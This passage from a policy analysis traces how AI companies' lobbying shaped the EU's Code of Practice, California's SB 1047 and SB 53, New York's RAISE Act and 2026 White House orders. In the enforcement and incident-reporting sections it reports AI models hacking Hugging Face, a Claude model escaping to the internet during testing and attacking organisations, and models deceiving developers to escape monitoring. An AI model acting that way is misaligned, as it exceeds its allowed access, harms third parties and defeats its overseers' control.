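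Formally, this was ordinary consultation, since the experts decided what to write and the Commission and a board of member states had to approve the result. But the developers also met the chairs without the other participants, in a series of workshops.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation of this process by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, came out in spring 2025, while the experts were still finishing the text. It draws on interviews with insiders, several of whom asked for anonymity, and on confidential lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they probably chose evidence that fits their view. But the experts themselves list the provider workshops among the main features of the process, so the evidence for those workshops does not come only from the campaigners.

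According to the investigators, nearly half of the developers invited to the provider workshops were US companies, 15 in all, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations were limited to working groups and crowded plenary sessions. They could submit questions beforehand through an online tool and vote on which ones the chairs should answer, but could not unmute themselves or post comments. The investigators' sources said these organisations never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop too, and got one on 24 March 2025, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, the European consumers' organisation. Comments on the third draft closed six days later, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said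 officials told those present to expect only minor changes.

The workshops had some justification, because the experts needed technical facts that only developers had. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain also told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. But an adviser with a stake in the outcome is most useful when someone with the opposite interest can hear the advice and answer it, as in the debates with rebuttals that Krishna and Morgan modelled. Critics who had neither a seat at the workshops nor the minutes could not answer the developers' advice in this way.

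Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other organisations did outnumber developers by roughly ten to one, but this mattered less because participants did not vote on the text. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reported that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. His claim about the same channels is hard to reconcile with the workshops that only developers could attend.

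The investigators also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave the firm a partner award at the end of 2024, during the drafting. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of several model developers. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charges €15,000 to €30,000 a year for membership.

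These ties fit the definition of a conflict of interest given earlier, which does not require proof of bias. How much harm they could have done depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and summarised written comments, while the 13 experts wrote the text. Someone summarising hundreds of submissions can play down inconvenient ones, but the investigators found no instance of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said the ties were not illegal and did not automatically create a conflict, but could compromise the consultants. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

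### What changed between drafts

The investigation's best-known finding concerns discrimination. The experts' second draft, from December 2024, listed five risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk would have to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words for moving discrimination to a weaker list of optional risks. The experts moved it there in the third draft, from March 2025.

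The sequence suggests that lobbying influenced the draft, and the shared wording indicates that the two rivals either coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. But the match between a lobbying paper and a later draft does not prove that one caused the other. The companies also had a reasonable legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too, so discrimination arguably falls outside the definition. The second draft traced discrimination to models' "propensities" rather than their capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group that opposed the change, acknowledged in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the third draft rested on a narrow reading of this kind.

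The experts may have reached that reading on their own, been persuaded of it by the companies, or feared losing signatures. Only the last would amount to a de facto veto, and the published drafts don't show which of the three happened. The political mood had also shifted. In February 2025, after criticism from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, but reports of it date from late April, after the third draft had appeared.

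Opponents of the change then won back part of what they had lost. Civil society groups protested in a joint letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Virkkunen of their "great concern". The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a signatory to list the risks its model could pose, analyse them and identify the systemic ones. As the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) explains, the signatory must take into account risks to fundamental rights, which is a stronger requirement than listing them for "potential consideration". The final text also has a short list of risks that a signatory must assess whatever its own analysis finds, but the drafters did not restore discrimination to it. A company could therefore consider discrimination, conclude that its model posed no systemic risk of that kind,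 and go no further.

Copyright caused the most trouble. A representative of a non-profit told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft required a developer that acquired a dataset from another company to carry out "copyright due diligence". Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft instead required the developer to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

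This was a real concession, but the campaigners' comparison makes the starting point look stricter than it was. Even in the second draft, the developer promised only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances about the data, and did not have to check it work by work. The campaigners also contrast a ban on infringing uses of a model with a later promise of reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. But the second draft had separate measures on uses and on output, and the later promise seems more likely to have come from the one on output, which asked for "best efforts".

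The clearest evidence that developers changed the text comes from the experts' own notes to the second draft. According to these notes, developers objected to strict requirements for outside assessment before release, because there were still few assessors and because such a rule might grow into a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft. The experts responded by requiring outside assessment only if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to judge the risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff. It could also reject an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

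The experts explained this change, so its cause does not have to be inferred from the timing. It is less clear that the public lost by it, because the shortage of assessors was real, even if it was also convenient for the companies. Another objection probably improved the Code. The first draft required the report a company sent to the AI Office to match what the company used internally to make decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before it began. The experts dropped the requirement and instead asked companies for the reasoning behind each decision.

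Other changes also loosened the Code, but there is no record of who asked for them. The second draft required a company to review the adequacy of its safety framework at least every six months. The final text requires a review at least every 12 months, although a company must act sooner if it has good reason to think that the framework is failing. The third draft also removed all the "key performance indicators" from the earlier commitments, including a target of giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request. The experts said that sharper reporting commitments replaced them. Not all the revisions favoured developers. BEUC, which thought the third draft too weak overall, welcomed a new duty to keep a model's documentation for ten years after withdrawing the model.

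### Why officials wanted signatures, and what that was worth

A company's refusal to sign the Code mattered even though the Act bound everyone. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) explain why in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati works on European AI governance at the Future Society, a non-profit. They argued that some people in the EU had turned big companies' signatures into "the currency of the Code's success", partly to look friendly to innovation and partly to calm relations with Washington. A code that the leading developers rejected would have looked like a failure of the Act, so each of them could ask for changes in return for signing.

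Several companies used that position. Meta's chief lobbyist said that it would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, noted that a number of large developers had said they would not sign the version before the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati write that, near the end of drafting, a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. An anonymous civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies, so officials did not want to concede everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

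Under the third draft, the companies also had a say over later changes. The AI Office could encourage updates to the Code, but "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign such updates". A company that had signed the 2025 version could therefore decline a stricter one, which is close to the veto over amendments discussed in the previous section.

However, refusing to sign did not free a company from the Act, whose duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The company had to prove compliance another way, which Nemitz and Oueslati describe as extensive work because it must show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements just as effectively. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act therefore worked as a backstop, because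 refusing always had disadvantages. If the AI Office judges other methods against the Code, a stricter Code also makes refusal more burdensome, so a company cannot escape a demanding measure just by declining to sign.

Article 56 also allowed the Commission to set "common rules" through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, if the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office judged it inadequate. A refusal to sign would not by itself have triggered that power, but the Commission could also use an implementing act to give the Code general validity. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to "underplay its hand", since it could adopt the Code, perhaps in a more rigorous version, without the companies' signatures. They also predicted that American courts would treat a refusal to follow the Code as evidence of negligence, though no court had yet ruled on this.

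Whether these powers worried the companies depended on whether they expected the Commission to use them. The Commission could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs in response to European fines on US technology companies. But the US government also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which suggests that it, at least, thought refusing would hurt them.

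### Who signed

The experts delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act and about three weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission and the member states' board then confirmed that it was adequate. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer. According to the page, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

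Meta announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati took the timing as evidence that the decision had little to do with the Code's content. If so, no concession would have persuaded Meta to sign. In July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The Commission went ahead without Meta, so no single developer could block the Code.

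Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", The Decoder reported. The text Google signed gave fundamental rights more weight than the third draft had. This suggests that the experts conceded more on this point in March than they needed to, unless other changes in Google's favour made up for it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people for this task, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan 2026), and Bertuzzi reports that the Commission hopes to draw on a panel of scientists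 and on specialised AI safety firms. An office this small also has a practical reason to want signatures, because checking many companies against one code is easier than judging a different method of compliance for each.

In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, called the supervision before August "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He wrote that the office now expected developers to have signed the Code or to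 have complied with its three chapters in another way, so the Code seems to be a standard even for companies that did not sign it.

The first serious test of the code involves two companies that did sign it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

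Some in Europe worry about how this will affect the AI Office's use of its limited staff. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the CDT told Euronews that the Commission should not devote all its enforcement to cyberattacks and loss of control, and should also ask whether companies have adequately considered fundamental rights. The final Code makes this harder to check for rights than for the risks on its mandatory list, because a company has more freedom to decide that a risk to rights is not systemic.

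A fine faces two other obstacles. One is opposition from Washington, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The other is the Act's exemption for research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the hacks, which happened during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*; Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code may help the Commission here, because its signatories recognised that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the Code is voluntary, so a fine would still have to rest on a breach of the Act.

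## California and New York: how state AI safety bills changed under company pressure

US states have set rules for frontier developers through ordinary legislation, which binds companies whether or not they sign anything. A company that dislikes a bill has to persuade legislators to amend it or the governor to veto it. Legislatures publish each version of a bill, so anyone can see what changed, but seldom who asked for the change.

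### SB 1047 and what Anthropic asked for

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in early 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before training such a model, Digital Trends reported. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to check who was buying very large amounts of computing power. The early version would also have set up a state body to oversee developers and called for a public computing cluster (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

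In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with amendments. The company agreed that private firms lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that frontier developers should publish safety plans. It objected to a provision, then in the bill, that let the state sue a developer before any harm had occurred if its precautions did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, that its own safety policy had turned out to be full of ambiguities when first applied to a product, and that officials who had never built such models could easily require the wrong things.

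Anthropic proposed instead that developers write and publish their own plans. The state would act before a catastrophe only if a developer had no plan, ignored or lied about its plan, or posed an imminent danger. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic called this liability the core of its proposal.

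The letter also asked for many smaller changes, such as abolishing the planned Frontier Model Division, removing references to perjury, and allowing 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Some of these changes fixed plain mistakes in the bill. One clause seemed to forbid outside testing of a model until someone had already tested it. Another extended whistleblower duties to every contractor, which Anthropic thought might include food vendors.

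The committee amended the bill in mid-August. It removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care, and limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. All the changes addressed points in Anthropic's letter. But the final bill kept the 72-hour deadline and the duties on cloud companies, and created a smaller Board of Frontier Models.

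Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) credited the company with helping to bring about the revisions. The evidence for this influence is better than for most claims of industry influence on AI law, because Anthropic's requests are public and dated before the changes. Anthropic had said it would support the bill only if lawmakers accepted every amendment, yet it gave qualified support even though they did not accept them all. If lawmakers had treated Anthropic's original terms as final, they would have conceded more than they needed to.

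OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government, not the states, should regulate the safety of frontier models. In a letter to Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and asked him to veto it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had been "amended substantially" but thought it still had serious problems. The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies, and Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer.

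### The governor's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. California's constitution gives the governor that power, though two-thirds of each house can override a veto. The companies had no power to veto the bill themselves, so their opposition amounted to a de facto veto only if Newsom would have signed it otherwise.

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) rejected opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no business solving it. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, even when the system was not used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about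 what AI systems can do. Early in the message, he wrote that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 also applies only above a threshold of computing power, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom could reply that ignoring smaller models matters less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, because a badly aimed disclosure rule does less damage than badly aimed liability. That is a fair point, but it implies that the real problem with SB 1047 was its severity, which is what the companies had complained about.

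Satisfying one large developer was not enough to get the bill past the governor, though this does not prove that the companies' opposition decided the outcome.

### SB 53

Newsom convened an expert group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that the state require more transparency, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and encourage outside checks on companies' safety claims. Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

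Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes what California's law requires. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. Every three months it must send the state a summary of its risk assessments for internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, even for repeat violations.

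SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no outside audits, no checks on cloud customers and no special liability for catastrophes. It mostly follows the design in Anthropic's 2024 letter, in which developers write their own plans and the state punishes dishonesty and broken promises. Its 15-day deadline is also the one Anthropic requested. But the law leaves out the liability that Anthropic had argued would give developers a reason to write good plans.

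The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, reported that amendments in the weeks before passage cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protection, relaxed the reporting rules and removed outside audits, after technology lobbyists had complained to Wiener. Under one of these amendments, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

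The newsroom asked for the lawmakers' correspondence with the industry. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials withheld the documents under an exemption in the state's public records law. So there is a public record of the complaints and the cuts, but not of whether the complaints led to the cuts.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill. OpenAI instead asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit on elections, mostly to help industry-friendly candidates in California.

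### The RAISE Act before and after the governor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. State Assembly member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he had given the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill. He said some engaged in detail, while venture capital firms in California declined to suggest edits and later funded efforts to defeat it.

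Lawmakers had already weakened the bill before they passed it. An earlier New York State Senate draft required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers, but the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did neither. The audit was gone months before the governor's amendments, although Cooley lists it among the provisions they removed. Lawmakers also made it harder to blame a developer for harm that someone else caused with its model. The earlier draft required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The passed text required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm to be foreseeable and preventable. The drafts don't show who asked for these changes.

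The version that passed was still fairly strong. It prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by crimes a model commits on its own. The state could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

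A New York governor can demand changes to a bill that has already passed, then sign it on the understanding that lawmakers will adopt the agreed changes the following year as "chapter amendments". In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of California's law, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. After negotiations she signed the original on 19 December. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

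The New York State Senate's text of the amendments has no ban on dangerous releases, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It defines a large developer by revenue instead of spending on computing power, which leaves out a well-funded start-up that trains a powerful model but sells nothing. It also omits the clause on models trained on the output of a larger one, a technique that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used. One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul's proposal, "They just let China off the hook."

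The sponsors won back some of what they had lost. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul first offered the 15-day deadline and later accepted 72 hours, counted from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by a charge on the large developers. Unlike any body under California's law, the office can write further rules, so New York could restore some of the lost requirements without returning to the legislature.

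However, the 72-hour deadline now covers fewer incidents. The version the legislature passed required companies to report any listed incident, including the theft of weights or a model acting on its own, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended version, an incident mostly has to cause death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that companies would report only after such harm. That is slightly overstated, because the definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they hacked Hugging Face in 2026. A similar incident would probably have counted under the version the legislature passed, but under the amended one it might depend on whether the model had deceived the company.

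| Text | Outside audits | Limits on release, or shutdown duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Yearly | Developer must be able to shut the model down | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | None | None | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, earlier draft | Yearly | No release if the risk is unreasonable | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
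| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | None | No release if the risk is unreasonable | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | None | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's law and the amended New York law also require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Who pushed for the rewrite

The loudest opponents of the RAISE Act were investors and trade groups. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator as backers of a campaign for a veto. Transformer found that one group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year, including on advertisements urging voters to write to the governor. Alphabet and Meta focused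 their lobbying in the state on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). But the industry was not united. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's legislation.

The link between lobbying and the final text is fairly direct for one provision, the ban on dangerous releases. WAMC (2025), a public radio station, reported that industry lobbyists urged Hochul to remove it and that she agreed. State senator Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores and negotiated it with Hochul, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists and that the governor's office had insisted on adopting California's approach.

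People on both sides of the bill raised money for Hochul. Dayen, in the *American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores had also co-hosted one, which raised about $250,000. Her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions. In her approval memo, Hochul complained that the duties the bill imposed were not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

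Hochul may not have been simply doing what lobbyists asked. Tech:NYC had publicly asked for something closer to California's law, but Lapowsky's sources said that it had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group wanted. She may have valued a single standard for its own sake, or expected trouble from other opponents. One source thought that a super PAC had "scared her".

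### The money spent against Alex Bores

That super PAC was Leading the Future, whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan. In December 2025, with the bill still on Hochul's desk and the primary more than six months away, the group launched an advertisement attacking him over the bill. The group says it supports regulating AI but wants Congress to take the lead. By mid-June 2026 it had spent $7.6 million opposing him, while groups with some funding from Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

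Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent to Micah Lasher's 39, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, because another super PAC, backed by Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million promoting Lasher, who also had the retiring congressman's endorsement, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* notes. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so the industry's critics did not lose a vote on AI.

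AI super PACs had by then spent more than $50 million across 35 elections, nearly $28 million of it from groups that favour safety rules, and Fortune (2026) judged that the companies were getting very little in return. But such spending can also influence officials it never targets. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a strategist working with Bores said the aim was to show every member of Congress what they would face if they regulated AI. If that worked, stricter bills would never be written, so no bill's drafting history would show the influence. Money from Anthropic raises a related worry, since a legislator who owes a seat to one developer has a reason to write rules that suit it.

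### Dilution or repair?

Industry advice did remove some unworkable parts of these bills, and the companies' defenders can say that it also made passage possible. The testing clause in SB 1047 needed repair, as did the whistleblower duties that covered every contractor. There was also a good case against letting a new agency set technical standards for a field that had none. Reasonable people could disagree about the ban on dangerous releases. Companies would have had to guess what a court would later call an unreasonable risk, although negligence law requires every other business to do the same.

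Lower fines are harder to defend on grounds of workability, because a fine of $10 million is as workable as one of $1 million. A wish for uniform rules does not explain the cut either. It might justify copying California's definitions, but New York kept its own reporting deadline and scale of fines, so it could have kept the higher figures too. Requiring a report of stolen weights only after someone is hurt does not make the report easier to write. Anthropic argued for a longer deadline so that staff would not have to file reports during an emergency, and a longer deadline alone would have met that concern.

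California lawmakers adopted many of Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it anyway. In New York, Transformer reported in October 2025 that insiders thought an outright veto of the RAISE Act unlikely. Polling put support for the bill at 84 percent. By December, Hochul was reportedly threatening a veto, and the sponsors accepted a deal that Gounardes described as a pragmatic compromise. They may have been right that the choice was between this law and none, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Hochul would have carried out the threat.

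By Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, there is strong evidence that companies pushed for changes and that the bills changed in their favor. The evidence that the pressure caused the changes is good for Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047, fairly good for New York's release ban, and circumstantial for the late cuts to SB 53. If this is capture, it is the weak kind, because each of the resulting laws gives the public more than it had before. In all three cases, a company could block a bill only by persuading an elected official who was free to refuse.

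Illinois's law helps test the claim that the stricter provisions were impractical. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Lawmakers in California and New York had deleted audits from their bills. The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. A shortage of qualified auditors may have been a good reason not to require audits at once, but Illinois delayed them, along with the framework duties, until January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

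So the laws have not simply become weaker as states copied one another. But the Illinois law restores only part of what SB 1047 would have done, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds it otherwise very similar to the other two. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company whose framework promises very little could therefore pass.

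## Washington in 2026: orders dropped, softened and replaced by a voluntary accord

While the states legislated, federal rules for frontier developers in 2026 came almost entirely from the White House. The president can approve an order, shelve it or send it back for rewriting within a day, so a phone call to him could matter more than months of formal comment. Such calls leave little public record, so much of the evidence about the companies' influence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

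### The order that Trump did not sign

In the spring, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company limited its release. A senior official called the model a "red flashing light", according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times, that relies mostly on unnamed sources. White House staff spent months negotiating an order on government review of such models and consulted a range of industry executives.

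Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Their May draft was far milder, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains. Participation was voluntary, and the text explicitly ruled out a licence or any other compulsory permission. Participating companies would give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a period of at least 90 days, but the wording that Tech Policy Press quotes sets a maximum.

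The White House showed companies the draft order late on Tuesday 19 May. On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). On Thursday David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March, phoned the president to object, and Trump cancelled the signing. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as the other leaders of the last-minute push against the order. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

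Other companies had wanted the order. Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary vetting. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) found that tech companies broadly supported testing, and noted that the leading models already went through voluntary tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. One practical problem with the draft was that it was unclear whether a company that had lent the US government a model for up to 90 days could also share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

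### The June order, and the models Anthropic had to withdraw

The cancellation surprised and displeased Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who worried that AI-led cyberattacks could do serious damage to the banks. At their urging, Trump signed a slimmer order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. It offered the government up to a month with a model before release, and participation was still voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity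 and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

The cut from 90 days to 30 mattered less than it might seem, because both were upper limits in a voluntary scheme. Under either version, a company could have offered 20 days or none. Opponents may have fought so hard against an order they could have ignored because they feared that officials would come to expect a review that began as voluntary.

The government then showed that it could act without the companies' consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) gives this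 account and concludes that the government now runs a licensing system in practice, although the order signed on 2 June had said it was not creating one.

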